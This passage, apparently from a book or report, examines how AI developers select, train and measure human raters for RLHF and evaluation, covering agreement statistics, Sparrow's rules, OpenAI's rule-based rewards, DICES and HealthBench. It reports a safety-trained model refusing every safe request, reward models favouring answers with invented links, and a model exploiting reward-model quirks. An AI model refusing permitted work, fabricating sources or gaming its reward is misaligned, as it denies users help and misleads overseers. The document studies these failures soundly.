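Meta's approach in *Llama 2* (2023) was closer to OpenAI's, but on a far larger scale. Its raters had to match Meta's criteria on 80% of 42 questions in one screening test and on more than 26 of 31 in another. They then produced over 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, graded from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". Raters agreed more often when the two answers clearly differed. The reward model for safety showed a similar pattern, predicting the rater's choice 94% of the time in the top grade and 55% of the time in the bottom one, barely better than chance. Meta's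 researchers believed that people would prefer safer answers, so they left out of the safety data any comparison in which the rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, and the reward model did not learn from those preferences.

### What an agreement figure measures

All the percentages so far are raw agreement, the share of cases in which two people give the same judgment. This includes agreement by chance, which happens more often when one judgment is much more common than the other.

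Suppose two raters each mark two batches of 100 answers as harmful or safe. Harmful answers are fairly common in one batch and rare in the other. The raters agree on 90 answers in each batch.

| | Harm common | Harm rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters mark harmful | 10 | 1 |
| Both raters mark safe | 80 | 89 |
| Only the first rater marks harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater marks harmful | 5 | 5 |
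| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 74.5% | 88.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but used "harmful" as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

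Where harm is common, each rater marks 15 of 100 answers as harmful. By chance, both would choose "harmful" in 0.15 × 0.15 of cases and "safe" in 0.85 × 0.85, for a total of 0.745. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61. Where harm is rare, each rater marks only 6 answers as harmful, chance agreement rises to 0.887, and kappa falls to 0.11. This low kappa reflects a real problem, because the raters agree on only one of the 11 answers that at least one of them marked as harmful.

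Kappa in this form compares two raters, and it treats every disagreement as equally serious. A common variant for graded scales, which *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) uses, penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible still:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled at random. Alpha works with any number of raters, can account for how far apart two ratings are, and allows for missing ratings. *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), for example, used alpha because its five raters could leave some ratings blank. With two raters and complete data, alpha is very close to kappa.

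Some researchers blame kappa's fall in the rare-harm batch on the measure itself and call it the "kappa paradox". For this reason, *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) uses Gwet's AC1, which estimates much less chance agreement than kappa when one label dominates. On the invented batches above, AC1 is 0.87 where harm is common and 0.89 where it is rare, so it ranks them in the opposite order from kappa.

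The choice of agreement measure can change how a result looks. For *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about using AI for mental health, two researchers labeled 100 posts on 13 points. Their raw agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.95, AC1 from 0.64 to 0.94, and kappa from 0.37 to 0.60. They described this as "substantial to near-perfect agreement", which fits raw agreement and AC1 better than kappa. A human data team looking for rare dangerous answers should prefer kappa or alpha, or count how often raters agree on answers that at least one of them flagged. A team that wants to know how many labels in a batch are disputed can use raw agreement.

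Chance agreement is simpler to calculate for preference data. If the two answers appear in random order and raters can't declare a tie, they agree by chance about 50% of the time, and kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one. The 77% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues reported would correspond to a kappa of about 0.54, the 72.6% among InstructGPT's screened raters to 0.45, and Anthropic's 63% to 0.26.

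### Random mistakes and shared ones

How much disagreement between raters harms a model depends on what causes the disagreement. Some of it is random, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button. The Bradley-Terry formula makes the effect of such mistakes easy to calculate.

Take again a true reward gap of 2, at which raters choose the better answer 88% of the time, and suppose that one label in five flips at random. The better answer wins when a rater chose it and the label stayed put, or when a rater rejected it and the label flipped:

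0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.73

From a preference of 73%, the reward model learns a score gap of ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. Random mistakes have halved the true gap, but the better answer still scores higher. Larger gaps shrink by a greater proportion. With one label in five flipped, a true gap of 4 shrinks to about 1.3, and no learned gap can exceed 1.4, because even a perfect answer wins only 80% of the time. The reward model can still separate good answers from bad ones, but it is less reliable at separating excellent answers from good ones.

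Collecting more opinions can correct for random mistakes, which tend to cancel out. Stiennon and colleagues found that using the most common choice of three raters, instead of a single rater's choice, increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. This is about what we would expect if most of the mistakes were random. If every rater and researcher independently picked the better summary 83% of the time, a rater and a researcher would agree on 72% of pairs, and a majority of three raters would agree with a researcher on 78%. The match is only rough because real pairs vary in difficulty. A reward model also pools many people's choices, which may be why Anthropic's largest one agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the researchers agreed with the workers.

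Systematic mistakes are worse than random ones because raters err in the same direction. Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful", but the workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. Although checking a link takes seconds, the researchers had not expected workers to do much fact-checking.

Suppose an honest answer with no link deserves a reward 1 point higher than an answer with an invented link, but raters as a group add 1.5 points to any answer with a link. The reward model learns to score the answer with the invented link half a point higher, and it correctly predicts that 62% of raters will prefer that answer. More data from the same raters makes the estimate of this gap more precise but doesn't correct the order. RLHF then trains the language model to invent more links.

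Bai and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested their reward models on pairs of answers that researchers had written. In one pair, a user asks how American presidential elections work. In the first answer, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests a web search. In the second, it claims to have searched and gives a fluent explanation, but says there are 270 electors. There are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win. The reward models scored the false explanation much higher. The researchers pointed out that the models had never been trained on human-written answers of this kind, which may explain part of the failure.

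Careful raters do not always help, because the mistake can be in the instructions. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to reward humility about uncertain matters, and the finished model sometimes hedged even when the answer was obvious. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the instruction was partly to blame, in which case raters who followed it more carefully would have made the hedging worse.

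Correcting for chance agreement does not expose a mistake that all raters share. If every rater always chose the answer with a link, kappa and alpha would both be 1, even if all the links were dead. Splitting the data doesn't expose a shared mistake either. Anthropic trained separate reward models on two halves of its dataset, trained a language model to score highly on one of them, and scored the results with the other. The two scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples, which showed that the language model had begun to exploit quirks of one reward model. A preference for links would not be detected this way because it would be present in both halves.

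A team can also raise agreement without making the judgments more accurate. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes a collection of safety judgments by 70 full-time raters. The researchers and raters at first disagreed about what counted as a harmless reply. The researchers decided that their criteria had been too simple, redesigned the task, and began to accept a batch only if their inspection found at least 90% agreement. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to around 90%. The raters had learned the researchers' definition of harm, and on questions such as gun control another team might have taught them a different one. High agreement is still useful, because a reward model can't learn a definition that raters apply inconsistently.

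### Newer measurements and thinner disclosures

Later studies suggest that paid judges of AI answers still often disagree. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, researchers gave 50 university graduates ten easy comparisons and required nine correct answers. They chose 16 people and collected four judgments on each pair of answers. Despite this screening, average agreement was 67%, below InstructGPT's figure, ranging from about 60% to 74% by type of task.

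For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 workers recruited through Prolific judged 900 replies on how well an AI assistant respected the user's ability to make decisions. Alpha was only 0.32 between one worker and the average of the others, but 0.58 between OpenAI's o3 and the workers' average. Where the model and the workers disagreed, the researchers tended to side with the model and suggested that workers may have lacked knowledge or time. This doesn't establish that the model judges better, because a single worker's score is lowered by mistakes that would partly cancel out in an average. The researchers had also written the criteria the model applied, which may have inclined them to agree with it.

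The form of the question also affects raters' judgments, as Irving and Askell had expected. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a finding by Bansal and colleagues that preferences inferred from ratings of single answers differ significantly from those people express by ranking answers.

Outsiders know much less about the raters behind current products. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) used ten questions to review the public documents on six model families, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. He found that developers usually explain what raters do, such as comparing two answers, but give little detail on how they select and train raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data.

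The closed models became less transparent over time. Chalkidis found nothing on how OpenAI selected raters after InstructGPT. For Anthropic, he found general statements that outside platforms hire and manage its data workers. Google's documents on Gemini mentioned diversity among raters for "certain" projects but gave no information on screening or the number of comparisons raters made. Chalkidis worries that this lack of transparency hides the labor behind the models.

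His survey has at least one weak point. OpenAI's table gives the source of InstructGPT's prompts, and contractors ranked the answers, but he counts about 41,000 of the prompts as preference data from OpenAI's customers and wonders how customers could have ranked answers without training. His general finding doesn't depend on this detail. A lab's silence is also weak evidence about its practice. OpenAI's recent advertisements for human data staff list measuring quality among the duties, so the company presumably still collects figures like those of 2020 and 2022.

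### How much of this was research

Stiennon and colleagues come closest to a study of human judgment. They compared one opinion with three and filtered data with unfiltered data, and the lesson that disagreeing raters may be worth keeping could be useful well beyond Reddit posts. They also published their instructions and nearly 65,000 comparisons. But they had no independent standard for a good summary. They defined it as one that was good "according to our judgments", so a rater who saw something they had missed would have counted as wrong. They made some summaries false on purpose by swapping the roles of the people in them, and their larger reward model chose the original 97% of the time. This tested only the reward model, but the same method would work on raters.

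OpenAI compared InstructGPT's screened raters with an unscreened group, which addressed the general question of whether one group's preferences hold for another. The researchers called the experiment preliminary. A stronger version would have assigned people to the groups at random and had both groups judge the same answers, which would also have shown whether the screening test helped. OpenAI published the raters' instructions but not the raters' comparisons of answers.

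Anthropic did best on openness, releasing about 160,000 comparisons that other researchers can examine for its workers' biases. It did little to compare the raters themselves. Its researchers noticed that data from workers outside the United States seemed worse, but they relied on spot checks and said they had made no systematic study. Meta similarly observed in *Llama 2* that data from different vendors could lead to markedly different models. A careful experiment on the reasons for these differences would have interested anyone who buys human data.

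All of these projects were mainly about training models, and the work with raters served that purpose. The researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic wrote to raters, answered their questions and settled hard cases themselves. This gave them many chances to learn how people judge AI systems, and they recorded some of what they learned in appendices. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that someone should still study how different instructions and interface designs change the data raters produce, and how those changes affect the finished model.

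## Writing the guidelines: DeepMind's Sparrow and OpenAI's safety rules

A guideline may start from a wish such as "the model should not give medical advice". Raters cannot apply it until someone decides what counts as advice, and the practical way to decide is to draft a rule and try it on hard cases. Suppose a few raters and researchers judge the same twenty conversations under a first draft. They agree that the model should not tell a user to double a dose of blood-pressure tablets, but they disagree about an answer that explains what blood pressure is. The team adds an exception for general questions about medicine and tries again. Once the researchers have settled the disputed cases, they can keep some as gold items to test raters and use others for practice. When the rule changes, raters who learned the old version have to learn the new one, and the team may have to discard their earlier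 judgments.

Chalkidis pieced together a similar sequence from the early papers. Developers set objectives, choose a form of feedback, and select and train raters, sometimes with a pilot. They may revise earlier decisions as the data comes in. DeepMind and OpenAI have each published a fuller account of how they wrote rules for raters, including what went wrong.

### Sparrow's 23 rules

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answered factual questions and could show evidence from a web search. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2019 case for social scientists, was a co-author. The researchers broke down helpful, correct and harmless conversation into 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". Raters would see a different rule in each conversation, so each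 rule had to be short and make sense on its own.

The researchers based the helpfulness rules on faults they had noticed in the untrained model, such as repeating itself. They based the harm rules on published classifications of harmful language, because the model seldom wrote anything harmful unless a user provoked it. A lawyer at the company helped word the rules on medical, legal and financial advice. Under the medical rule, the model should not give an impression of medical authority and should suggest asking a doctor, but it may answer general questions about biology and medicine.

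Before seeing real data, raters did five to ten practice tasks written by the researchers. After each one, they saw the correct answer and an explanation. For the tasks that involved rating, the researchers used data only from people who passed at least 75% of a set of check questions. They also surveyed raters about their well-being, and some said they felt bad about what they had said to provoke the model. The researchers then changed the instructions to say that they understood these conversations might not reflect a rater's beliefs.

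In the adversarial task, a rater saw one rule, tried to steer Sparrow into breaking it, and then judged the result on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers dropped the "unsure" ratings. They tested 18 of the rules, and Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations. For most rules, it did much better than the model before training. The 8% figure relies on the raters' judgment of their own attempts, and they may have missed subtle violations or been too quick to claim success.

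Training did not help with the rules on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspected several causes. Sparrow often found web pages that supported a bad answer, and the researchers had collected less data on these rules to protect raters from distress. They had also divided the work among raters, and many of those who chose between Sparrow's answers had never done the rule tasks. These raters may have rewarded answers that broke rules they didn't know about.

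The researchers also tested whether specific rules work better than a general one. They collected 1,078 conversations with the untrained model. In about half, raters tried to make it break one specific rule. In the rest, they tried to make it say anything harmful, with the specific rules listed as examples. Other raters then judged all the conversations. Raters were more likely to make the model break a given rule when they were aiming at that rule, and the difference was especially large for financial advice, which few people seem to think of as a harm. Raters also agreed more when judging specific rules. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 when the researchers combined raters' answers about those rules into a single verdict, and 0.37 when raters judged general harm. The general rule was still useful, because at least 19 conversations revealed harms that none of the specific rules covered.

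This experiment has three of the four marks of research. It addresses a question that matters beyond one dataset, it compares conditions, and the researchers published their rules and methods. It lacks an independent check, because only other raters decided what counted as a violation. The lawyer who helped word the rules on advice could have provided a check for those rules by judging a sample of the conversations.

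More specific rules are not always better. Glaese and colleagues gave raters at most five rules to consider at once, because people can keep only a handful in mind, and suggested experiments with people to find out how detailed the rules should be. They also called for more cognitive science, including work on how people react to evidence that contradicts their beliefs.

Some harms show up only across many conversations. A model could follow the rule against stereotypes every time and still rarely mention women when users ask about notable scientists. On one test of gender stereotypes, reinforcement learning raised the model's bias score from 0.06 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no lean either way and 1 means every answer fits the stereotype. A rater who sees one conversation at a time cannot catch such a pattern, however well written the rule is.

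### What OpenAI left out of its instructions

OpenAI's raters had more experience than Sparrow's, but gaps in their instructions still caused serious problems. The raters hired for *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) knew the company's policies and had labeled similar material for several months. They produced four answers to each prompt with a model's help and scored them from 1 to 7. When the model should refuse a request, a short apology with a plain refusal earned a 7, a long-winded refusal earned less, and an answer with forbidden content earned a 1.

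The first model trained on this data refused every safe request in the researchers' test set. Its safety score was "perfect" because it avoided dangerous answers by refusing everything. The researchers traced the problem to their instructions to raters. They had asked for diverse answers to each prompt but had not specified how often the answers to a safe request should include a refusal with a low score. Only a third of the safe requests had one. The data held three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones, so the reward model scored refusals of safe requests almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but this was enough to make the finished model refuse safe requests.

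The problem came from the mix of examples, and could have arisen even if every judgment was correct. A polite refusal of a dangerous request deserves a high score, and checking raters against gold items would have found no errors. The researchers discovered the problem only after they had trained a model. They repaired the data by hand, replacing one of the weaker answers to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50.

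In another experiment, some raters preferred answers about self-harm that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not help someone in another country. Mu and colleagues cited this as an example of raters falling back on their own assumptions when instructions are too vague. They described reviewing a sample of labels each week to look for such gaps and issuing new instructions where needed. During data collection, they had to explain what they meant by "diverse" and give examples.

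### Rules that a model applies

The researchers' alternative was to have a language model apply the rules. They split the policy into simple statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user's morals. A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. These probabilities then adjust the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

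R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Most of the φ values are probabilities from the grader, and each w is a weight. The table shows how this could work for a request to write malware, using invented numbers and only two statements. Refusing has a weight of +5, and judgmental language has −2.

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Probability that it refuses | Probability that it is judgmental | Total |
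|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology and refusal | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5.65 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 4.15 |
| Working malware | 3.0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

On helpfulness alone, the answer containing malware would score highest. Adding the rules puts the answers in the intended order. To find suitable weights, the researchers generated answers of known quality and penalised weights under which a better answer did not score at least one point above a worse one. The real system used around 20 such quantities for each kind of response. For a safe request, the order is reversed, and a refusal loses points during training.

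Raters still supplied the preferences behind the helpfulness score. The researchers labeled 518 answers themselves as a gold set and rewrote the grader's instructions until its labels matched theirs. This resembles training a rater, except that a better instruction immediately applies to all the data. The method also needs a capable grader. The largest model they tried was right about 94% of the time on the gold set, and the smallest about 44%.

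For the main comparison, researchers on the team judged answers from three models without knowing which model wrote each answer. The prompts included 283 safe requests and 70 that called for a refusal.

| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Added human safety data, after repair | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
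| Added rules applied by a model | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the first two figures with equal weight, and by this measure the human safety data did worse than no safety data. A company that cares more about avoiding dangerous answers than avoiding needless refusals might still choose the model trained on human data, the only one of the three that produced no forbidden content in this test. The result also doesn't show that models apply rules better than people do, because the two methods also differed in how the rules entered training, and nobody tried the human version again with better instructions from the start.

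The study has two of the four marks of oversight research, since it compares conditions and OpenAI released code and example data. But its main question is how to train a model, and its findings about raters came from things going wrong. The judges were experts in the policy they were testing, so the scores measure how well each model followed OpenAI's rules, not whether the rules were good. Mu and colleagues left the writing of the policy out of scope and assumed that the relevant stakeholders had already discussed it. They thought rules would be harder to write for subjective tasks such as writing a good essay, and suggested using human preferences for the essay's overall coherence. They also warned that moving feedback from people to models reduces human supervision and may magnify the models' biases.

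### Guidelines beside published specifications

Developers now also write general documents, known as constitutions or model specs, about how their models should behave, but guidelines are still needed. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that both people and language models label data using such policies, and that the wording is often open to interpretation. They cite a constitution that requires outputs to "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Two raters could accept this principle and still disagree about an answer on inheritance tax. Someone has to decide what the principle means for such cases, whether the rater is a person or a model.

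In August 2026, OpenAI was still advertising for program managers to write instructions for raters. Chalkidis found that developers give little detail on how they train raters, so outsiders can't tell how closely those instructions follow the published documents.

### Three reasons to ask a rater

A guideline also has to make clear whose opinion the rater should give. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. In the first, extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to review, and the designers may overrule them freely. In the second, evidence, raters tell the designers something they don't already know, about the world or about what a community thinks. In the third, authority, raters decide the matter because they represent the public.

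Suppose a user asks a model for a five-day fasting plan, the model provides one, and a lab wants to know whether the answer is harmful. If the lab followed Coyne's criteria, it would run the campaign differently for each role.

| Role | Whom to select | How to word the question | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | "Does this answer break our policy on health?" | Gold items from the designers, agreement among raters | Majority verdict |
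| Evidence about a fact | Doctors and dietitians | "Given what you know, could this plan injure someone?" | Agreement among raters | Majority verdict |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views | "Would most people in your community call this harmful?" | Neither gold items nor agreement | Share of raters on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be allowed to give this answer?" | Neither gold items nor agreement | A fair voting rule, perhaps with protection for minorities |

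Suppose that 101 raters answer and 61 of them say yes. Under extension, the other 40 have misread the policy, and the designers can retrain them. If the question is about a fact, the majority is strong evidence, provided that each rater is more likely to be right than wrong and that they judge independently. A majority of 101 would be right about 98% of the time if each rater is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time, so a large crowd of laypeople who share a misconception about fasting is worse than a single layperson. If the question is about opinion, about 60% of people object, and a yes-or-no label would not record that. Under authority, the result is a decision, and the lab should act on it even if its own staff disagree.

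Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension and Anthropic's early assistant as evidence. He also classes Sparrow as evidence, because whether an answer offers financial advice sounds like a factual question. This is only partly convincing, because DeepMind's researchers taught raters with practice tasks that the researchers had answered themselves, and Coyne himself treats testing raters against designers' labels as a sign of extension. Sparrow's raters seem to report what an answer contains while applying rules that someone else wrote.

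Confusion between the roles can spoil data. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that a rater couldn't know from this whether to apply company policy, their own sense of harm or the community's, and that such vagueness may partly explain low agreement among raters. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. A simple trial would have three randomly chosen groups of raters judge the same answers, with the question worded differently for each group. Coyne calls for studies of how instructions affect judgments. InstructGPT's researchers had called for such studies four years earlier.

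### When disagreement is information

Google and two British universities built a dataset for studying disagreement among raters. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In the more tightly designed part, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations. The second part has 990 conversations, each rated about 70 times by a pool of 173 people from the United States and India.

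Most projects use three to five raters per conversation. If people are evenly split over a conversation, three randomly chosen raters will still all agree a quarter of the time, which hides the disagreement. With more than 100 raters, the split is hard to miss, and researchers can see whether it follows age, gender or ethnicity.

*SimBench* (2025) reproduces the overall question in the larger set, which is whether the rater perceives the chatbot's last reply to be unsafe "for any reason". This wording invites raters to give their own view rather than apply a company's policy.

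Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, but did not remove anyone for holding unusual opinions. Trust and safety experts labeled the same 350 conversations, so anyone can compare an expert's label with the range of raters' labels.

Latine raters agreed with one another most by a standard measure of reliability, but White raters agreed most by the share who chose the most popular answer. Multiracial raters agreed least by the second measure, though only 13 of them remained after the exclusions. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) notes that the dataset is demographically unbalanced, and *PluriHarms* (2026) notes that the conversations were not chosen systematically for their potential to divide people. DICES is therefore better evidence that people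 disagree about safety than of how much any one group differs from the rest.

DICES still has three of the four marks of research, the same three as the Sparrow experiment on specific and general rules. It addresses a general question about human judgment, compares groups and is open to anyone. It has no independent standard of truth, but one may not exist for questions about what people find offensive.

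Disagreement is not always a sign of different values, however. Oesterling and colleagues separate three causes, each with its own remedy:

- A rater may have misunderstood the task, for example by judging the user's question when the instructions said to judge only the reply. Better training should help.
- The policy may be unclear. A ban on offensive language doesn't settle whether a history lesson may quote a slur, so someone has to rewrite the rule.
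- Raters may understand the rule and hold different views of harm. The lab then has to decide whose view should count, and more training would only hide the question.

To tell these apart, the researchers built a small statistical model of each rater. They marked which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appeared in each text, then worked out which concepts led a given rater to answer "unsafe". If one rater reacts to any mention of a weapon and another only to instructions for using it, their models should differ. This requires no extra work from the raters, who often can't explain their own decisions accurately. The models predicted labels with more than 80% accuracy in tests where language models did the labeling, but people may be harder to predict. The researchers then applied the method to DICES and reported systematic differences in what demographic groups treat as unsafe. They concede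 that unclear rules and different values often overlap, because clarifying a rule may mean choosing between values.

A human data team that takes the majority vote doesn't learn which of the three causes produced the disagreement. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) suggests that apparent noise among raters may be an essential safety signal. A minority may recognise a threat or an insult that most raters have never encountered. The same pattern could come from a few raters who skipped the instructions, so a team should look at the cases before deciding whether to keep the dissent.

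### Whose rules they are

When a company writes the guidelines, trains raters on them and drops the raters who disagree, the finished model reflects the company's preferences. Chalkidis calls this corporate alignment and objects that developers present narrow aims for a commercial service as universal human values. Coyne accepts part of the criticism, since extension gives power to a small group of unelected designers. A large and varied pool of raters wouldn't change this if their job was to guess what the designers would say.

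Coyne replies that extension also keeps responsibility in one place. If a model gives harmful advice under a rule the company wrote, the company can't blame its raters. A company that says it deferred to experts or to the public has a partial excuse, but the excuse is false if its staff set the gold items and removed dissenters. He also thinks a developer is entitled to choose its product's tone, because its name is on the product. He prefers a representative body for politically divisive questions, and people who know the facts for questions such as the dose of a medicine. This division is sensible, though companies would have to run several campaigns, which would cost more than running one.

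The reply works only if outsiders can hold the company to account, which requires knowing what the rule is and who is responsible for it. Chalkidis found that developers often leave unclear who chose their models' objectives and rarely say which objective takes priority when two conflict. A user whose harmless question is refused therefore cannot tell whether the company intended the refusal or, as with OpenAI's first attempt, someone forgot to ask raters for enough bad examples.

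## Recruiting experts to write grading criteria: HealthBench and GDPval

As models improved, more of their remaining mistakes were ones that raters without professional training could miss, and labs began to recruit doctors, lawyers and other professionals to judge the models' answers. Suppose a parent asks a model what to do about a six-week-old baby with a fever. One answer tells them to go to hospital now, and the other suggests fluids and checking again in the morning. If both are calm and well written, a rater without medical training may prefer the second because it is more reassuring, although doctors treat a fever at that age as urgent.

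Ranking answers wastes much of a professional's expensive time. A ranking records which of two answers a doctor preferred but not why, and the doctor has to start again with the next pair. In *PRBench*, a test of legal and financial reasoning from the vendor Scale AI, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) object that rankings are coarse, noisy and hard to interpret. If the doctor instead writes the reasons down as a rubric, a model can apply them to any number of new answers.

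### Scoring an answer with a rubric

The table shows an invented rubric for the question about the baby, with the verdicts on one answer.

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical care | +7 | Yes |
| Explains how to take a baby's temperature reliably | +5 | No |
| Recommends a fever medicine without telling the parent to ask a doctor first | −4 | Yes |

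The third criterion describes a fault, so an answer that meets it loses points. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical answers released in 2025, divides the points an answer earns by the most it could have earned, as *TheraAgent* (2026) explains. Only positive criteria count towards the maximum:

(7 − 4) / (7 + 5) = 3 / 12 = 0.25

An answer that only sent the parent to a doctor would score 7/12, or 0.58. An answer that met only the third criterion would score −0.33. A model's overall score is its average across all conversations, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

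The weights are medical opinions too. If another doctor thought the careless advice about medicine deserved −8, the score for the answer in the table would fall from 0.25 to −0.08.

PRBench's rules for writing criteria show that the job takes skill. Each criterion should test one thing, contain everything the grader needs, and be clear enough that most readers would agree whether an answer meets it. No two criteria should penalise the same mistake, and the full set should describe a perfect answer. To weight each criterion, writers first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number between −10 and 10. Akyürek and colleagues believe this made the weights more consistent.

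### What 262 physicians produced

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to *Dissecting HealthBench*. The 262 physicians who worked on it came from 60 countries, spoke 49 languages, and had trained in 26 medical fields. The project took a year.

OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 to decide whether answers meet the criteria. To check whether the model applies them as physicians do, OpenAI collected 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts from 186 of the physicians. The verdicts cover 34 "consensus" criteria that recur across many conversations, so they are weaker evidence about the thousands of criteria that a physician wrote for a single conversation. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the verdicts. Separately, for *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, two physicians reviewed the criteria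 for 200 of the consensus cases and kept only the criteria that had a clear and clinically meaningful pass mark. This left eight cases with no criteria.

OpenAI measured agreement with the macro F1 score, which calculates F1 separately for "met" and "not met" and averages the two. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right that often but score only 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 against the physicians, who scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme of the conversation. The model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

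This is a lower standard than it sounds, because physicians who judged the same answer by the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Nearly all cases had only two judges, and their agreement corrected for chance was a kappa of roughly 0.37. Judging answers from more recent models hasn't proved much easier. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, pairs of physicians judged answers from models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 and agreed on 75.6% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.51.

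Borgohain and Mariathas found that little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between individual physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, the criterion being judged explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Leaving out the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so better screening of physicians would not have helped much.

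Missing information had the clearest effect on disagreement. Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% when the conversation was clear but the medicine itself was uncertain. The second rate was almost the same as when nothing was uncertain. Physicians seem to agree on whether an answer handles an open medical question well, but seem to fill gaps in a patient's story differently. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation, so clearer conversations would not remove most of the disagreement.

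OpenAI also had physicians write their own answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them, while answers they wrote without a model scored lowest. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the physicians. This may partly reflect the scoring, since busy doctors write briefly and answers earn rubric points for each thing they mention. OpenAI's follow-up, HealthBench Professional, uses clinicians' own questions and adjusts scores for length (*InclusionMed*, 2026). At least three physicians reviewed each example (OpenMFM, *HealthBench Professional*, 2026).

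### Fourteen years' experience and a blind comparison

OpenAI's other large project with experts, *GDPval*, kept comparisons as its main measure. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do the work of 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, film editors and property managers. They chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, then the five occupations in each with the highest total wages among those done mainly on a computer.

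Experts needed at least four years in the occupation, and they averaged 14. They also needed a record of promotion and recognition, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants to write tasks. Each expert turned a piece of real work into a request, often with reference files, and supplied the finished product. The work took a professional seven hours on average.

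Other people reviewed each of the 1,320 tasks at least three times. OpenAI's researchers read the tasks and promoted the experts who wrote the best ones to be the first reviewers. The strongest reviewers then helped find and train more. This method spreads a standard efficiently, but it has the same weakness as InstructGPT's screening test, because it selects people whose work the researchers like.

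For the 220 tasks in the public "gold" set, experts in the same occupation compared the human's work with a model's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. The experts could sometimes guess which work was the model's, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Each verdict counted as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. OpenAI measured agreement between two verdicts as:

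agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two experts get an agreement score of 1 if they both prefer the model's answer, 0 if they prefer opposite answers, and 0.5 if one prefers the model's answer and the other calls a tie. Average agreement was 71% between experts and 66% between experts and an automated grader based on GPT-5.

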